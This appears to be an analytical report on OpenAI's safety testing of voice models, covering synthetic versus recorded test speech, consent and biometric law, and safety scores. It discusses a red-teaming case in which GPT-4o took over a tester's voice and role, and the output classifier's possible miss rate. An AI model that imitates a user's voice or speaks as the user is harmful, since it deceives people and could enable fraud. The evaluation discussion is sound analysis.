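The nearest substitute for a comparison on harmful requests is Qwen2-Audio's handling of unanswerable questions, which was about the same for synthetic and human speech. But noticing that a passage lacks a fact is different from recognising a harmful request, and Qwen2-Audio was bad at noticing missing facts with any speaker.

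There is some reason to expect similar refusal rates for synthetic and human speech when the recordings are clean. A harmful request is usually still recognisable if the model misrecognises a word or two, and general speech models seem to rely much more on words than on tone. A person who hesitates, rephrases and talks over the model might get different results, but the unusual wording and timing could matter more than the human voice.

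OpenAI was in a good position to check whether GPT-4o responds the same way to synthetic and human speech, because its red teamers had made many harmful requests aloud. It could have transcribed a sample of these requests, had Voice Engine read out the same words, and compared GPT-4o's decisions on each pair. In a hypothetical test of 500 requests, GPT-4o might give an unsafe answer only to the human version of 15 requests and only to the synthetic version of 5. The rate of unsafe answers would then be 2 percentage points higher for human speech, and chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven only about 4% of the time. At ten seconds each, the 500 human recordings would last less than an hour and a half.

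## When GPT-4o copied a tester's voice

The best-known recording from the red-teaming campaign is a short clip that OpenAI published in the web version of the system card. In it, a tester talks with GPT-4o, which answers in a man's voice. The model suddenly shouts "No!" and then continues its sentence in a voice like the tester's.

The imitation misled at least one listener. In *ChatGPT unexpectedly began speaking in a user's cloned voice during testing*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one participant thought the model had said only "No!" and that the woman speaking afterwards was the tester. Others explained that this voice was also the model's.

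OpenAI describes such cases as rare but gives no count, and it doesn't say when in the campaign this one happened. Ahmad and colleagues use the case as their example of a new risk that red teaming uncovered. OpenAI's converted text tests, which scored only transcripts, would probably have missed it.

### Accidental imitation and deliberate cloning

This fault differs from the deliberate cloning in the accent tests, where OpenAI used cloned voices for the user's speech. In the clip, GPT-4o imitated the tester's voice in its own reply, which OpenAI had not intended. The clip is therefore not evidence that OpenAI cloned red teamers' voices for its tests.

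OpenAI's wording adds to the confusion. In the PDF of the system card, OpenAI calls its tests for this fault "evaluations for voice cloning", although the fault involves no decision to clone anyone. It also discusses the fault together with a different danger, that a user might upload a recording of someone else and ask GPT-4o to give a speech in that person's voice. OpenAI compares that danger to the risks of Voice Engine. Unlike a fraudster, who would want such an imitation, the tester in the clip got one by accident.

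### How the user's voice becomes available to copy

A conversation in Advanced Voice Mode begins with a system message, which contains the developer's instructions and a sample of the preset voice that the model should use. GPT-4o has to reproduce that voice in each conversation, using the same general ability that lets it generate other voices from short clips.

The user's speech is also audio in the same conversation. GPT-4o is autoregressive, meaning that it generates its reply piece by piece and bases each piece on everything that came before, including the voice sample, its own earlier replies and everything the user has said. After a minute or two, the conversation may contain more of the user's voice than the model would need to imitate it. The model has to rely on its training to use the voice in the sample instead.

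OpenAI hasn't explained why the model sometimes uses the wrong voice. One plausible explanation is that it fails to stop at the end of its turn. The most likely continuation of a conversation at that point is a reply from the user, so the model might generate that reply too, in the user's voice.

Two later posts in the forum thread fit this explanation. Both describe the model taking over the user's role as well as the voice. One user had two copies of ChatGPT talk to each other to solve a problem and told them to announce who was speaking. After a few exchanges, one copy introduced itself with the user's name and continued in the user's voice, even though its assigned voice was female and the user's was not. The other user asked about the programming language Python. The model answered, kept talking, and then replied to itself in an odd version of the user's voice, saying things the user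 might have said.

The second user had discussed personal matters in voice mode for months and felt that the model "really knows me". But the model doesn't need a stored profile to imitate someone's voice, because it can use their speech from the current conversation.

### Short and inaudible messages

In a footnote to the web version, OpenAI reports that it "correlated" some cases of imitation with short, often inaudible messages from the user. People produce these when they cough or use voice mode in a noisy place, such as a moving car. OpenAI adds that spoken conversations need more turns than typed ones, and that more of them are cut off or malformed.

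This also fits the idea that the model loses its place in the conversation. An almost empty message counts as a user turn but contains nothing to answer, so the model might supply the missing words itself. However, OpenAI reports a correlation in only some cases and doesn't say that a short message came before the "No!" in the clip.

Some press accounts were more definite. TechRadar's *It's not an echo* said that a noisy input had triggered the imitation. Heise's *ChatGPT imitated the user's voice during internal OpenAI tests* was more careful, noting that OpenAI had not explained the case in the clip. Heise also reported Ars Technica's suggestion that background noise might have acted like a prompt injection, an attack in which text or sound in the input overrides the developer's instructions.

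The comparison to prompt injection is useful because OpenAI's voice sample and the user's audio are parts of the same input to the model, so one can interfere with the other. But prompt injection normally involves an attacker, and a driver with a cough isn't trying to make the model do anything.

### Training on the approved voices

OpenAI's first safeguard came in post-training, the later stage of training in which a developer teaches a model how to behave. In every audio example for this stage, the ideal reply was in the voice of the sample in the system message, so the model learned to take its voice from that sample and not from the user.

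Such training makes imitation less likely but can't rule it out. It probably works least well in conversations unlike the training examples, which might include those full of coughs and half-finished turns. OpenAI acknowledges that unintentional voice generation remained a weakness of the model.

### The voice output classifier

The second safeguard, the voice output classifier, doesn't depend on the model's behaviour. It runs while GPT-4o speaks, and if it detects a mismatch, it blocks the output and the conversation ends. Because the classifier needs some speech to analyse, the user may still hear a moment of the wrong voice. The forum user with two copies of ChatGPT reported roughly this, saying that ChatGPT blocked the response right after the imitation.

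OpenAI tested the classifier on three kinds of wrong voice:

- speech in preset voices other than the assigned one
- clips in which the model had used a voice from the prompt
- a variety of human samples

It published the classifier's recall, which is the share of real mismatches that the classifier catches, and its precision, which is the share of its alarms that are correct.

| Language of the conversation | Precision | Recall |
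|---|---|---|
| English | 0.96 | 1.0 |
| Other languages | 0.95 | 1.0 |

OpenAI concludes that the classifier catches 100% of "meaningful deviations" from the assigned voice and that the remaining risk is minimal. But OpenAI doesn't define "meaningful" or say how many mismatches were in the test. Even if the classifier caught 100 out of 100 mismatches, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 3%.

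The test may also have been too easy, because OpenAI drew on red-teaming data for both the safeguards and their tests. If OpenAI used some of the same clips to develop and test the classifier, its recall score would overstate how well it detects new cases. According to the second forum user, an imitation continued for several remarks before anything stopped it, but nobody in the thread verified this account.

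### Why the precision score says little about false alarms

A precision of 0.96 sounds as if the classifier rarely interrupts a normal conversation, but it depends on how many mismatches were in the test. Suppose OpenAI tested the classifier on 1,000 conversations with a mismatch and 1,000 without one. With perfect recall, it raises 1,000 correct alarms. For these to make up 96% of all alarms, there must be about 42 false ones:

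1,000 / (1,000 + 42) ≈ 0.96

The classifier would therefore wrongly stop about 4% of normal conversations.

Real mismatches are much rarer than that. If they occurred in 1 of every 10,000 conversations, a million conversations would include 100. The classifier would catch all 100, but at the same 4% rate it would also raise about 41,700 false alarms among the other 999,900. Only about one alarm in 418 would be correct, so precision in actual use would be 0.24% rather than 96%.

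OpenAI doesn't give the proportion of mismatches in its test set, which greatly affects the result. The table below shows what a precision of 0.96 would imply for several possible test sets if real mismatches occurred in 1 of every 10,000 conversations.

| Normal conversations per mismatch in the test | Normal conversations wrongly stopped | False alarms per million conversations | Share of alarms that are correct |
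|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.2% | about 41,700 | 0.24% |
| 10 | 0.42% | about 4,170 | 2.3% |
| 100 | 0.042% | about 417 | 19% |
| 9,999 | 0.0004% | about 4 | 96% |

The last row is the only one where the test matches actual use, and it is unlikely to describe OpenAI's test. Even 100 mismatches would have required a million test conversations, and OpenAI's list of wrong voices suggests it collected mismatches deliberately. The first row may be too pessimistic, since a product that cut off one normal conversation in 24 would greatly annoy its users. The true false-alarm rate could be anywhere in the wide range between these two rows.

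Some false alarms are still acceptable to keep recall high, because a model that speaks in the user's voice could frighten people or attribute to them things they never said, while a dropped conversation is a nuisance. OpenAI calls the needless disconnections a problem of product quality and usability.

### Weaknesses in other languages

Multilingual red-teaming data helped OpenAI find that the classifier performs unevenly across languages. OpenAI warns that conversations in languages other than English may more often end unnecessarily. Heise misread this as a higher risk of imitation in those languages.

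The classifier's published precision is 0.96 in English and 0.95 across a sample of roughly the 20 most-spoken languages. In a balanced test, that would mean wrongly stopping 4.2% of normal conversations in English and 5.3% in the sample, or about a quarter more. This small difference could hide a much larger problem in one language, since OpenAI notes that performance varies among them. Suppose the test had the same number of conversations in each of 20 languages, and the classifier did as well in 19 of them as in English. It would then have to stop about 26% of normal conversations in the last one to produce the average. Speakers of that language would find the voice mode almost unusable, though the overall precision would still be 0.95.

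### Public reaction

Much of the coverage in August 2024 expressed alarm. Futurism called the imitation a "terrifying instance", and Laptop Mag said in the headline of *I was excited for this new ChatGPT feature* that its writer was now terrified of it.

Forum participants were more divided. One praised OpenAI for publishing the clip, and several worried about fraud or the psychological effect of hearing a machine speak in one's own voice. Another called the safeguards a "band-aid" that left the cause in place. That criticism is partly fair, because the classifier only interrupts an imitation that the model has already begun. But a model that can take its assigned voice from a sample can probably copy other voices too, so OpenAI would have had to change the product's design to remove the ability.

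### Later OpenAI voice models

OpenAI has not published a rate of accidental imitation for any later voice model, so it is unclear how often the fault still occurs. Developers have reported a related problem, in which the assigned voice changes but does not become the user's. In *Realtime API*, a developer using two GPT-4o voice models from December 2024 described replies in languages such as Hindi that switched from a female to a male voice partway through. In *Realtime API 1.5*, another developer reported that a female voice sometimes became more masculine mid-conversation, and that this still seemed to happen with the newer Realtime 2.

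OpenAI acknowledged milder faults after a 2025 update to Advanced Voice Mode. According to The Decoder, these included unexpected changes in pitch and invented sounds that resembled advertisements or background music.

OpenAI says GPT-Live uses predefined voices and has safeguards to stop it from imitating a real person. Red teamers tested the model without the system-level safeguards, and OpenAI reports its handling of voice cloning and impersonation was "policy-compliant by default". This is encouraging because it suggests the model didn't depend on a separate program to stop it from imitating people. However, the testers may mainly have asked the model to imitate people, which is a poor test for a fault that occurs when nobody asks. OpenAI gives no scores for a voice classifier this time.

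The new design may also have removed one suspected trigger. GPT-Live is full-duplex, so a cough no longer has to count as a user's turn. It is not known whether this makes voice imitation rarer.

OpenAI has since replaced the first GPT-Live models with GPT-Live-1.1 and a lighter version. kv.by's *OpenAI представила ИИ-модель GPT-Live-1.1*, a Russian-language news report, lists four areas where the new models' safety results got worse: sensitive content, mental health, emotional reliance and violence. It doesn't mention voice imitation. OpenAI still offers Advanced Voice Mode to subscribers who want to share video or their screen during a conversation.

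Since July 31, 2026, supported audio from GPT-Live has carried a SynthID watermark, a hidden signal that OpenAI's public verification tool can detect. If a user posts a recording in which ChatGPT seems to speak in the user's voice, the watermark could help show whether the model produced it.

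## Consent and the security of recorded voices

In March 2024 OpenAI published conditions for outside companies that wanted to clone voices with Voice Engine, and one condition was the speaker's consent. It has published almost nothing about the conditions under which it cloned voices for its own tests of GPT-4o, though it may well have had every speaker's permission. The speakers probably included some red teamers, but the same questions arise for anyone whose voice a developer clones for a test.

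### The rules for Voice Engine's partners

The partners that tested custom voices from late 2023 had agreed to OpenAI's usage policies, which prohibited impersonating anyone without consent or legal right. Their terms also required "explicit and informed consent" from the original speaker. Partners had to tell listeners clearly that the voice was AI-generated, and they could not let individual users create their own voices. OpenAI watermarked the audio to trace a clip's origin and monitored how partners used the system.

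OpenAI thought a wide release would need two more safeguards. One was a check that the original speaker was knowingly adding their voice to the service. The other was a "no-go voice list" to detect and block voices too similar to those of prominent people.

Some of these rules don't make sense for an internal test. GPT-4o was the only intended listener, and telling it that the caller was synthetic could have changed the result. The consent rule also applies to a test, because there is still a real speaker. OpenAI hasn't said whether its staff had to follow that rule.

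### What OpenAI has disclosed about its own tests

OpenAI said in June 2024 that when it first tested Voice Engine on "public and private voice samples", it used the output only for internal testing and not to train the models in its products. This assurance covers the synthetic speech from an early prototype, but not the voice samples or the later tests of GPT-4o.

It is hard to tell from the words "public" and "private" whether a speaker consented to cloning. A public sample is presumably a recording that anyone could find, whose speaker may never have agreed to it, while a private sample could come from a willing employee.

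In the system card, OpenAI doesn't say what the 27 speakers agreed to, where it stored their samples or whether it deleted them. The omission is weak evidence of anything, since developers don't normally include contracts in a report on a model's risks. Some companies publish more about the people they record. PolyAI, which makes voice assistants, has a privacy notice called *Voice Actors* that lists the personal data the company collects from actors, including their native language and accent, and gives the purpose and legal basis for using it.

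Ahmad and colleagues mention informed consent in their white paper on red teaming, along with fair pay and mental health resources, but they present it as protection against the psychological harm of thinking like an attacker and handling disturbing content. They don't say what the testers had agreed to about their voices.

The published terms of OpenAI's Red Teaming Network cover pay and confidentiality, and state that projects may remain confidential indefinitely. They don't mention voice recordings, which OpenAI may have covered in a later agreement for the GPT-4o project.

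Testers have occasionally described their terms publicly. Most of the GPT-4 red teamers interviewed by the Financial Times (2023) earned about $100 an hour for 10 to 40 hours of work. But no GPT-4o tester appears to have said publicly what their agreement allowed OpenAI to do with their voice, and OpenAI has not published the agreements.

An unpublished agreement could easily have allowed cloning. Freelance contracts often give the client broad rights to the freelancer's work, and a tester might have signed a clause that let OpenAI use all recordings for safety research. Whether that would count as *informed* consent depends partly on whether the tester knew that OpenAI could clone their voice from such a recording. OpenAI announced this ability only after the campaign had begun, though it may have told the earliest testers in confidence.

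### What consent to cloning would have to cover

A person who agrees to a recording knows what they said in it, but a clone of their voice can be made to say anything, so consent to cloning also has to cover words they never spoke.

A speaker's consent matters more for a refusal test than for a trivia question, because refusal tests consist largely of requests that a decent person wouldn't make. OpenAI's written safety tests include requests for extremist propaganda and for sexual content involving minors. A red teamer who chose to make such a request as part of the job might still object to a copy of their voice making hundreds of requests that someone else wrote. OpenAI doesn't say which voices read its most harmful prompts aloud. If it used preset voices, the actors behind them might also object, since they auditioned to be the voice of an assistant.

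Voice actors' contracts can treat recording and cloning as separate permissions. One clause of Equity New Zealand's *Voice Actor Generative AI Agreement* (2025) forbids the other party to sell or transfer the original files without the actor's written permission. Another forbids agreements to use the actor's voice for AI, including text-to-speech and speech-to-speech, without the actor's knowledge and consent. A test team could similarly ask red teamers for one permission to record their attacks and another to clone their voices.

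Consent would also need a time limit or a clear purpose. OpenAI says that data from a red-teaming campaign can go into repeatable automated tests of future model updates. Such tests are most useful when they stay the same, so a developer has a good reason to keep using the same voices for years. Someone who agreed to help test GPT-4o wouldn't necessarily expect the developer to use their voice to test every later model.

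Deleting a speaker's recordings may not delete the cloned voice, because some companies make a separate computer model of each speaker's voice. Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for text to speech* describes such a model as a set of parameters that contains no recordings but can still mimic the speaker.

Voice Engine doesn't need a separate model for each speaker, so OpenAI could stop producing new speech from a voice sample by deleting every copy of the sample. But the finished test clips would remain, and a few clips of the same speaker would together be long enough to serve as a new sample. A promise to delete someone's voice therefore has to cover the clips too.

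Speakers could withdraw later without ruining a test, as long as the developer had kept a separate score for each voice. If one of the 27 speakers withdrew, the developer could delete that speaker's clips and recalculate its earlier averages from the other 26.

### The present procedure for custom voices

OpenAI now requires recorded consent from anyone whose voice a customer clones through its API, the service that developers use to build on its models. Under OpenAI's instructions, the customer must upload two recordings, one of which has the speaker reading a fixed sentence, available in 16 languages. In the English version, the speaker says they own the voice and adds, "I consent to OpenAI using this voice to create a synthetic voice model." The request fails if the speaker departs from the script.

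The other recording, a voice sample of up to 60 seconds, must come from the same person. OpenAI limits the service to eligible customers, who can each create at most 20 voices from recordings. Customers still have to request access through the sales team, according to OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026).

This procedure is a version of the speaker check that OpenAI proposed in 2024. A customer can't simply clone a stranger's voice from a podcast, because the stranger is unlikely to have said the required sentence. Someone could try to forge the sentence with another cloning program, and OpenAI doesn't explain how it would detect that.

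The consent sentence is better evidence that the speaker took part than that they understood how their voice would be used. It covers the creation of a voice model but not what the voice will say, which customer will use it or for how long. Microsoft uses a slightly more specific sentence for a similar service, in which the speaker gives their own name and the company's and agrees to both the creation and the use of a synthetic voice. With either sentence, a safety test would also need a written agreement that explains the harmful prompts and the reuse on later models.

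OpenAI also offers prompt-to-voice, a feature that lets customers create a voice without recording anyone, by describing its accent, age and pitch in words. Under OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated in November 2026, customers may not use it to reproduce a person's voice without express consent and all necessary rights. A test team using voices made this way could avoid most of the consent problem, but an accent generated from a description may be a stereotype, whereas a clone at least starts from a real speaker.

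OpenAI hasn't said whether its own test teams follow the procedure it requires of customers.

### Why stored samples are a security risk

When OpenAI announced Voice Engine, it urged institutions to stop using voice authentication for access to bank accounts and other sensitive information. A bank that uses voice authentication compares the caller's voice with a stored recording or measurements taken from one, so a sufficiently good clone could pass the check.

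A stolen collection of voice samples may remain useful to criminals for as long as banks, employers or relatives trust those voices, because the speakers cannot change their voices the way they could change a stolen password.

The risk added by a stolen recording varies a lot between speakers. For a lecturer with hours of talks online, the theft of another 15 seconds adds little, because a criminal could already clone that voice. For someone who has never published a recording, the stolen sample might be the only one a criminal could use. GPT-4o's testers included specialists in finance and cybersecurity, some of whom may have access to systems worth attacking.

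OpenAI's published list of red teamers is a normal courtesy, and an anonymous recording is still hard to match to a name on it. But labelling the files with each speaker's country and accent would make matching easier, and labelling them with names would identify the speakers to anyone who stole the recordings.

Recordings also put testers at risk because of what they say in them. A red teamer may have asked, in their own voice, for help with fraud or an attack, and a clip leaked without context could damage their reputation. A clone reading a similar request could sound just as incriminating, but if OpenAI watermarks its internal test audio, the watermark could help prove that the clone is synthetic. With a genuine recording, the tester would have to prove that the request was part of a test.

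A developer can easily reduce these risks by storing names separately from recordings, restricting access to both, and deleting the samples once it has made the clips. OpenAI has not said which of these precautions it took with the 27 samples.

### Biometric privacy law

Whether a voice sample counts as biometric data depends on where the speaker lives and what the developer does with the sample. The best-known American law on the subject, Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, protects "voiceprints" along with fingerprints and scans of the eyes, hands and face.

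Before a company collects a voiceprint, it must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and get a written release. It must also publish a policy for destroying the data once that purpose is fulfilled or within three years of its last contact with the person, whichever comes first.

The act doesn't define a voiceprint, but courts have distinguished it from an ordinary recording. The term usually means a set of measurements that can identify a speaker. In *Carpenter v. McDonald's* (2022), a federal judge let a claim over an automated drive-through proceed because the customer had plausibly alleged that the system measured voices in this way. In *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that data from a face scan falls under the act only if it can identify someone.

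To clone a voice, Voice Engine has to extract enough information from a sample to imitate the speaker. That information might well identify them too, although an accent test does not need to identify anyone. No court appears to have decided whether this makes it a voiceprint. Checking that a consent recording and a sample come from the same person is a clearer case of voiceprinting, because its purpose is to compare voices. The check that protects speakers from unauthorised cloning may therefore itself require biometric consent.

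A test team with speakers in Illinois is safest if it gets the written release and sets a deletion date. A person can claim $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. Since an amendment in August 2024, repeated collection of the same person's data by the same method counts as one violation. If a developer had recklessly collected voiceprints from 27 speakers in Illinois, these damages would total $135,000, so the risk of a lawsuit is a fairly weak incentive for a large company with a small test set.

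Texas also requires notice and consent before a company captures voiceprints for a commercial purpose. But since January 1, 2026, its law has exempted biometric data used to develop, train or evaluate AI systems, unless someone uses the system to identify a specific individual. An accent test with cloned voices would probably qualify for this exemption, so the two states' laws would treat much the same activity differently.

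In the European Union, a recording of an identifiable person is personal data under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), even if nobody uses it to identify them. A developer covered by the regulation needs a legal basis for using the recording, such as consent, a contract or a legitimate interest. The developer must tell the speaker the purpose and how long it will keep the recording, and must store it securely. If a recording is stolen and the theft puts people at risk, the developer generally has to notify the regulator within 72 hours of discovering the theft.

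The GDPR's stricter rules for biometric data, which usually require the developer to get explicit consent, apply only when the purpose is to identify someone uniquely. Cloning a voice to ask trivia questions probably doesn't count, but a collection of voices sorted by accent might get special protection for a different reason, if it reveals the speakers' ethnic origin.

If the developer relies on consent, the speaker must be able to withdraw it as easily as they gave it. Withdrawal doesn't make earlier tests unlawful, but the developer must stop using the voice and will normally have to delete it. Consent must also be freely given, which a test team could more easily show if red teamers could refuse cloning without losing the job.

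The GDPR might not protect every European who worked on GPT-4o. It covers activities connected with a company's establishment in the EU, as well as companies elsewhere that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. Whether it covers an American company that hires a freelance tester in Poland depends on details such as which part of the company made the contract and used the recordings.

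### Voice-replica laws and disputes

Newer laws directly address imitations of a person's voice, but most concern commercial or public use. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, protects people against unauthorised use of their voice, including simulations. A company can be liable for knowingly making an imitation available to the public without permission, but keeping a clip on a test server is unlikely to count as making it available.

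A California law, AB 2602, is more relevant to testers because it concerns contracts for personal or professional services. A clause that lets a digital replica do work the person would otherwise have done in person is unenforceable if it lacks a reasonably specific description of the intended uses. This applies only if the person had no lawyer or union representing them in the negotiation. The law covers new performances by a replica from January 1, 2025, so it came too late for the original GPT-4o tests but could apply to later clips made from the same samples.

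It is debatable whether a clone of a red teamer's voice replaces work that the person would otherwise have done. Reading 1,000 questions aloud is work, but OpenAI would probably never have hired a chemist or a lawyer to do it. A test team can avoid the problem by describing the uses in the contract, which could state, for example, that a synthetic copy of the tester's voice will read general-knowledge questions and harmful requests to OpenAI's models until a certain date.

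Several voice actors have gone to court over cloned voices. According to the Speech Technology article *BeyondWords and the Open Voice Network Partner on Voice Actor Protections*, TikTok settled a lawsuit with the actor Bev Standing over the unauthorised use of her voice in its text-to-speech feature. The article also describes a model contract, released in response to such concerns, that encourages actors to keep control of their voices and earn royalties from them.

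*Lehrman v. Lovo* is closer to the situation of people who record speech for research. Two actors alleged that they had sold recordings to people who turned out to work for Lovo, a company that sells synthetic voices. One said the buyer had promised to use the recordings only for academic research, and the other said the buyer had described them as test scripts for internal use. Both alleged that Lovo then sold clones of their voices. In July 2025 a federal judge in New York dismissed the trademark claims and most of the copyright claims, but let the actors proceed with claims under the state's laws on contracts, consumer protection and the commercial use of a person's voice.

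The judge was deciding only whether the allegations, if true, could support a case. Nothing comparable is known about OpenAI, which says it released GPT-4o only with voices from professional actors. Still, the lawsuit shows how much can depend on what speakers are told about the purpose of a recording before they make it.

### Whether unheard audio can harm anyone

A developer could reasonably reply that cloning is dangerous mainly because it deceives people, and internal test audio is played only to a model. Nobody loses money or hears the speaker apparently say something shameful. The speaker also loses no work, since no developer would pay people to read tens of thousands of questions. The test may also help people with the same accent by revealing that the model works poorly for them.

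This reply is convincing about deception, and the Tennessee law similarly concentrates on what reaches the public. The reply is less convincing about storage, because a voice sample is just as useful to a thief if the developer never played it to anyone, and the developer has to protect each new clip.

Developers sometimes publish audio that was recorded for internal testing. OpenAI published the clip in which GPT-4o shouts "No!" and then imitates a red teamer, so the public has heard both the tester and the imitation. The tester may have agreed to that. But a developer can have good reasons to publish test audio later, and a promise of purely internal use would then be too narrow.

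Some people would also object to a copy of their voice asking for child abuse material, even if nobody ever heard it. A developer can't tell which speakers would object without asking them, and asking 27 people would take very little time. If someone refused, the developer could find another speaker with a similar accent.

Asking testers for permission to clone their voices is harder once a developer already has a large collection of their recordings. This is a good reason to include cloning in the original agreement, with a separate box to tick. Failing to ask is less serious when the cloned voices have no audience, but that is a poor reason not to ask when asking takes so little effort.

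## Test audio at OpenAI since 2024 and at other developers

OpenAI built one safety test for GPT-Live-1, the voice model it released in July 2026, from synthetic speech and another from recordings that ChatGPT users had agreed to share. The new model was far safer than Advanced Voice Mode on the synthetic test. The improvement was much smaller on the real recordings, where the new model scored lower than Advanced Voice Mode on one subject.

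### Safety tests with users' recordings

The recordings came from people who had chosen to share their voice conversations to help improve OpenAI's models. Before using a recording, OpenAI checks that it has the user's permission and that the user hasn't since opted out or deleted the data. It also takes steps to remove personal information.

OpenAI doesn't say whether those steps change the voice itself. If they remove only details such as names and addresses, the voice could still identify the speaker. If they disguise the voice, the model receives altered speech, perhaps with a weaker accent than the original caller's.

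These recordings can include the background noise, hesitation and genuine distress that were missing from the clips OpenAI made with Voice Engine in 2024. But they may not represent all callers, because someone who talks to ChatGPT about suicide is probably less willing than most to share the conversation.

OpenAI describes the procedure in a single sentence, saying that it transcribes the audio, generates the model's response and evaluates the response for safety. Read literally, this could mean that GPT-Live-1 received only the transcript, in which case the recordings tested how it responded to the words but not how it processed speech. More likely, the model received the audio and the transcript was for the grader, since OpenAI's announcement calls these tests "audio-native".

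Replaying an old conversation to a new model is also difficult, because the user's second remark answered the old model's reply and may make no sense after a different one. OpenAI may have kept the old model's replies and had GPT-Live-1 produce only the final response. In that case, GPT-Live-1 would sometimes have continued a conversation that the old model had already handled badly.

For each subject, OpenAI deliberately built the test around hard cases, conversations in which the models behind Advanced Voice Mode had not yet given ideal responses. This tends to favour any new model. Suppose two models each answer 100 out of 10,000 conversations badly, and 40 of those conversations are the same. On a test made from the first model's 100 failures, the second model would answer 60 well, although the two models fail equally often.

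Advanced Voice Mode didn't fail most of this test, so the effect was evidently milder than in the example. Some of its original responses may have been acceptable but not ideal, and a model can answer the same prompt differently the second time. OpenAI warns that the scores don't measure how often the models fail in real use.

### Safety tests with synthetic speech

For the other test, OpenAI generated new prompts from its safety policies and related guidance, then converted them to speech. In 2024 it had mainly converted existing tests. Writing new prompts let it test the exact boundaries of a policy and include dangerous requests so rare that a collection of users' recordings might not contain any.

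OpenAI doesn't name the synthesiser or the voices, which could have been presets, clones or generated from a written description. The GPT-Live system card also includes no test like the 2024 accent experiment, so it doesn't show whether the new models work less well for some speakers than for others.

The table gives the scores of the full-size models. OpenAI doesn't define the scores, but they are presumably the share of responses that followed its safety policies.

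| Subject | Users' recordings: Advanced Voice Mode | Users' recordings: GPT-Live-1 | Synthetic speech: Advanced Voice Mode | Synthetic speech: GPT-Live-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Illicit behaviour | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| Mental health | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Personal data | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
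| Self-harm | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| Hate | not tested | not tested | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Gore | not tested | not tested | 0.61 | 0.97 |
| Average of the first six | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.94 |

On the six subjects in both tests, the average share of bad responses fell by almost four fifths with synthetic speech, from 28% to 6%, and by just over a third with users' recordings, from 11% to 7%. The pattern was similar for GPT-Live-1 mini, the smaller model that free users get. Its average share was 7.5% with synthetic speech, compared with 30.5% for its predecessor. With users' recordings, it was about 10%, compared with 18.5%.

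GPT-Live-1 scored 0.97 for illicit behaviour on both tests, but the results differed for emotional reliance, a user's unhealthy dependence on the AI. In that category, GPT-Live-1 did 19 points better than Advanced Voice Mode on the synthetic prompts and 6 points worse on the users' recordings. If OpenAI had tested only with synthetic speech, it would have concluded that its new model handled emotional reliance much better.

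This doesn't show that the synthetic voices caused the difference, because the two tests also used different words. According to OpenAI, users' conversations are often longer and more ambiguous, and users may keep trying to steer the model towards an unsafe answer. Emotional reliance seems particularly hard to capture in a prompt written from a policy, since it usually develops over many friendly exchanges, none of which looks alarming by itself.

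OpenAI may also have trained GPT-Live-1 on prompts much like the synthetic ones, since the same safety policies presumably guided both its training and this test. OpenAI says a strong synthetic score shows that safety training works for clear, intentionally constructed risks but may not carry over to real use. Goodarzi and colleagues saw a comparable effect in the speech recogniser they trained on cloned children's voices.

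OpenAI describes the 6-point fall in emotional reliance as slight and not statistically significant. If it used the usual threshold and treated the two models' results as independent, it had at most about 270 examples on this subject. With 200, it would have missed a real 6-point fall about 60% of the time. The way OpenAI chose the conversations should also have favoured the new model, which is another reason to take the lower score seriously.

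### What the scores leave out

For GPT-4o, OpenAI published one score for avoiding unsafe answers and another for avoiding over-refusal. The GPT-Live system card has only safety scores, which can't show whether GPT-Live-1 improved partly by refusing more harmless requests.

The card also doesn't compare typed requests with the same requests read aloud. That comparison would be harder to interpret now, because GPT-Live-1 can pass difficult questions to another model, which at launch was GPT-5.5. OpenAI ran its tests with this delegation switched on, as it is in ChatGPT. A good answer to a request about illicit behaviour might therefore be partly due to GPT-5.5's safety training, whereas Advanced Voice Mode didn't delegate requests to another model.

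Delegation partly brings back the older chain of programs. In the developer version, OpenAI describes the second model as a text model. GPT-Live-1 processes the caller's accent and tone, but the text model gets only what is passed on in writing. When testing the whole system, evaluators can't easily tell whether a wrong answer came from an error in recognizing the question, passing it on or reasoning about it.

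OpenAI's internal and external red teamers worked in several languages and covered some risks that the two tests did not. They first tested the model before it had any safety training, to establish a baseline, and did two more rounds as OpenAI improved it. OpenAI doesn't say how many testers there were or whether it reused their recordings.

One of their subjects was "child-coded voice", which OpenAI doesn't define. It could mean that the user sounds like a child or that the model does. If it means the user, the choice of test audio matters a great deal, because an adult imitating a child may be a poor substitute, and the synthetic children's voices that Tay and colleagues tested were much easier to transcribe than real ones.

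Outsiders had little to compare these results with because, as *One model talks another one thinks* points out, every comparison OpenAI published at the launch was with Advanced Voice Mode. Those figures also can't be compared with GPT-4o's 2024 scores, because OpenAI had picked the new prompts for their difficulty and tested the latest version of the product. Advanced Voice Mode's 0.63 for illicit behaviour therefore doesn't show that it had become less safe since 2024.

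### GPT-Live-1.1 and its weaker safety results

GPT-Live-1.1 replaced GPT-Live-1 in ChatGPT from October 15, 2026. According to Xataka's *ChatGPT ya tenía algunas de las voces más naturales de la IA*, it came with new voices for French, German, Hindi, Japanese, Korean and Mexican Spanish, and more natural accents in several languages. At a demonstration in July, a TechCrunch journalist had heard GPT-Live-1 speak Hindi with a strong American accent, a fault that a grader can't detect if it reads only transcripts.

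The update had worse safety results in four areas, according to kv.by. These probably correspond to OpenAI's categories of sexual content, mental health, emotional reliance and gore. OpenAI reportedly plans to investigate the causes and do better in later releases.

The result for emotional reliance is the most worrying of the four because GPT-Live-1 had already scored lower than Advanced Voice Mode on users' recordings, and two declines in a row are harder to dismiss as chance than one. However, the second decline may come from a different test. In July, only the synthetic test covered gore, so if OpenAI kept the same design, at least the decline for gore came from synthetic speech.

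The version for developers, released on November 19, apparently did better. Diario TI's *OpenAI abarata los agentes de voz que esperan en silencio*, citing an analysis by the website i-SCOOP, reports that it improved on GPT-Live-1 in eight safety categories, while the ChatGPT version had significant declines in four. Diario TI also describes the two as the same model, so different instructions, settings or test prompts could explain the difference in results.

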